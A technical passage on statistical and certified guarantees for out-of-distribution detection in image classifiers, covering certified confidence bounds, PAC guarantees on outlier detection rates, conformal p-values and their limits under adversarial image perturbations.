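Certificates are more informative before deployment, when the developers know which images are outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues certified a confidence of at most 22.7% around a chimpanzee photograph, so any threshold above 22.7% makes the system reject the photograph and every version of it in which no pixel value changes by more than 0.01. The operator of a sorting machine could certify photographs of stones and glass in the same way. But moving a stone by one pixel usually changes the values along its edges by much more than 0.01, so the new photograph needs its own certificate.

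The certified regions around even a long list of images cover almost none of the input space. A cube of radius 0.01 has sides of length 0.02, so it fills at most $0.02^{3072}$ of the permitted pixel range for CIFAR-10, or about $10^{-5219}$. Certified cubes around all 50 million of GOOD's training outliers would fill less than $10^{-5211}$ of that range. Most of the remaining space consists of noise-like images, so volume exaggerates the practical problem, but nearly all other photographs are also in that space.

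An attacker who can choose the picture may not need to alter it. ProoD accepts 48% of unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs at the 95% threshold, so submitting a few would probably be enough. Meinke and colleagues considered defining the worst case over all possible outliers instead of over a ball around each one, but rejected the idea because a single high-confidence outlier would bring the resulting AUC close to zero.

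### A guaranteed share of detected outliers

Another kind of guarantee covers the share of outliers that a system detects. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to choose a threshold that detects, say, 90% of them. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the promised rate holds with high probability, to within a small error. The paper's example is a program that identifies insects in water samples and should report species missing from its training data.

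The method needs a clean set of in-distribution examples and a second, unlabelled set in which a known fraction $\alpha$ are outliers. A detector gives each example an anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual inputs. For any threshold, let $F_0$ be the share of in-distribution examples with scores at or below it, $F_m$ the share of the mixed set and $F_a$ the share of outliers. Then

$$F_m = (1-\alpha)F_0 + \alpha F_a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F_a = \frac{F_m - (1-\alpha)F_0}{\alpha}.$$

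Suppose that $\alpha$ is 10%, and 90% of the clean set and 81.5% of the mixed set score at or below some threshold. The formula gives $(0.815 - 0.81)/0.1 = 0.05$, so an alarm at this threshold misses 5% of the outliers. This calculation requires no labelled outliers.

With finite samples, both shares contain errors, and dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies them. If the target is to miss at most a share $q$ of outliers, the system misses at most $q + \epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ when each set contains more than

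$$n = \frac{1}{2} \ln\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right) \left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^2 \left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

examples. Here $\epsilon$ is an error in the detection rate, not a radius. With $q$, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ all equal to 0.05, the guarantee is a detection rate of at least 90% with probability 95%. It requires about 7,900 examples per set if half of the mixed set are outliers, 315,000 if a tenth are, and 35 million if one in a hundred is.

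The guarantee holds for any detector, but a poor detector raises many false alarms on in-distribution inputs. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), the extended version of the work, reports false-alarm rates from 0.06% to 85.05% on six standard datasets, with a target of detecting 95% of outliers.

An upper bound on $\alpha$ also suffices if outliers tend to have higher scores than in-distribution inputs. However, overestimating $\alpha$ by at most one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by up to 24.6 points. Liu and colleagues know of no method that gives a guaranteed, useful upper bound on $\alpha$ from the two datasets alone, so the bound has to come from expert knowledge.

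The method also assumes that future outliers come from the same fixed distribution as those in the mixed set. This is a stronger version of the assumption that a reviewer had questioned about GOOD's training outliers. An attacker who alters outliers changes their distribution, and Liu and colleagues state that their guarantee is unsuitable for such settings. The guarantee also allows missed outliers to have any score, so it doesn't limit confidence at a particular image or in a ball.

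### Conformal tests and false alarms

Conformal tests limit how often a system rejects in-distribution inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare each arriving input with $n$ in-distribution examples that the developers did not use for training, the calibration set. With the classifier's confidence as the score, the p-value of an image $x$ is

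$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration images with confidence at most that of } x}{n+1}.$$

For example, if 20 of 999 calibration images have confidence no higher than that of $x$, its p-value is 0.021. A system that rejects images with p-values of at most 0.05 rejects an in-distribution image with probability at most 5%. This holds for any network if the new image and the calibration images are independent and come from the same distribution, because the new image is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

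This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one. With 999 calibration images, the actual false-alarm rate at a cut-off of 0.05 varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Bates and colleagues therefore construct stricter p-values that are valid for, say, 95% of calibration sets and for all cut-offs at once. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a suitable cut-off instead. In the example, a cut-off of 0.039 would keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with at least 95% probability.

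When a whole batch is tested for outliers, all its p-values depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence can push the error rate of Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, above its nominal level. In large samples with three times as many test images as calibration images, the error rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

The usual threshold at 95% acceptance is closely related to a conformal test. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) uses such a test, choosing what share of in-distribution inputs may be rejected and then setting the threshold from a calibration set. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, apply the stricter corrections to benchmark results because AUCs and false-positive rates from finite test sets can be too optimistic.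 They count outliers as positives, so their false-positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs rejected. With the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, the sampling error in the share of rejected images is about 0.2 percentage points, far too small to explain guaranteed rates near 100%.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms, which matters when people check every flagged input. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that outliers in the calibration set usually make the test too cautious, so it raises fewer false alarms than permitted but misses more outliers. If the outliers in the calibration set look more normal than the in-distribution examples, the false-alarm guarantee can fail.

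None of these tests limits the classifier's confidence on an outlier. If an attacker raises its confidence on the chimpanzee image to 99%, the image's p-value rises too and the system accepts it. The guarantee still holds because it covers only in-distribution images.

Attacks on in-distribution images can also break the guarantees of conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reviews this problem. Small changes to the images within an $l_2$ ball can make the set miss the correct label too often. One remedy combines randomised smoothing with an adjusted threshold.

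### From certified images to new outliers

Certificates and sampling guarantees can also be combined for outliers. The guaranteed false-positive rate of ProoD's detector on flowers, 65.2%, comes from a certified bound for each of 400 test images. If these images are a random sample from a larger collection, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 6.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.01 could then get at most 71.3% of the collection past the detector. This bound covers both attacks and new images, whereas the guarantee of Liu and colleagues does not cover attacks and the certificates alone do not cover new images. It applies only to flower photographs from the same source.
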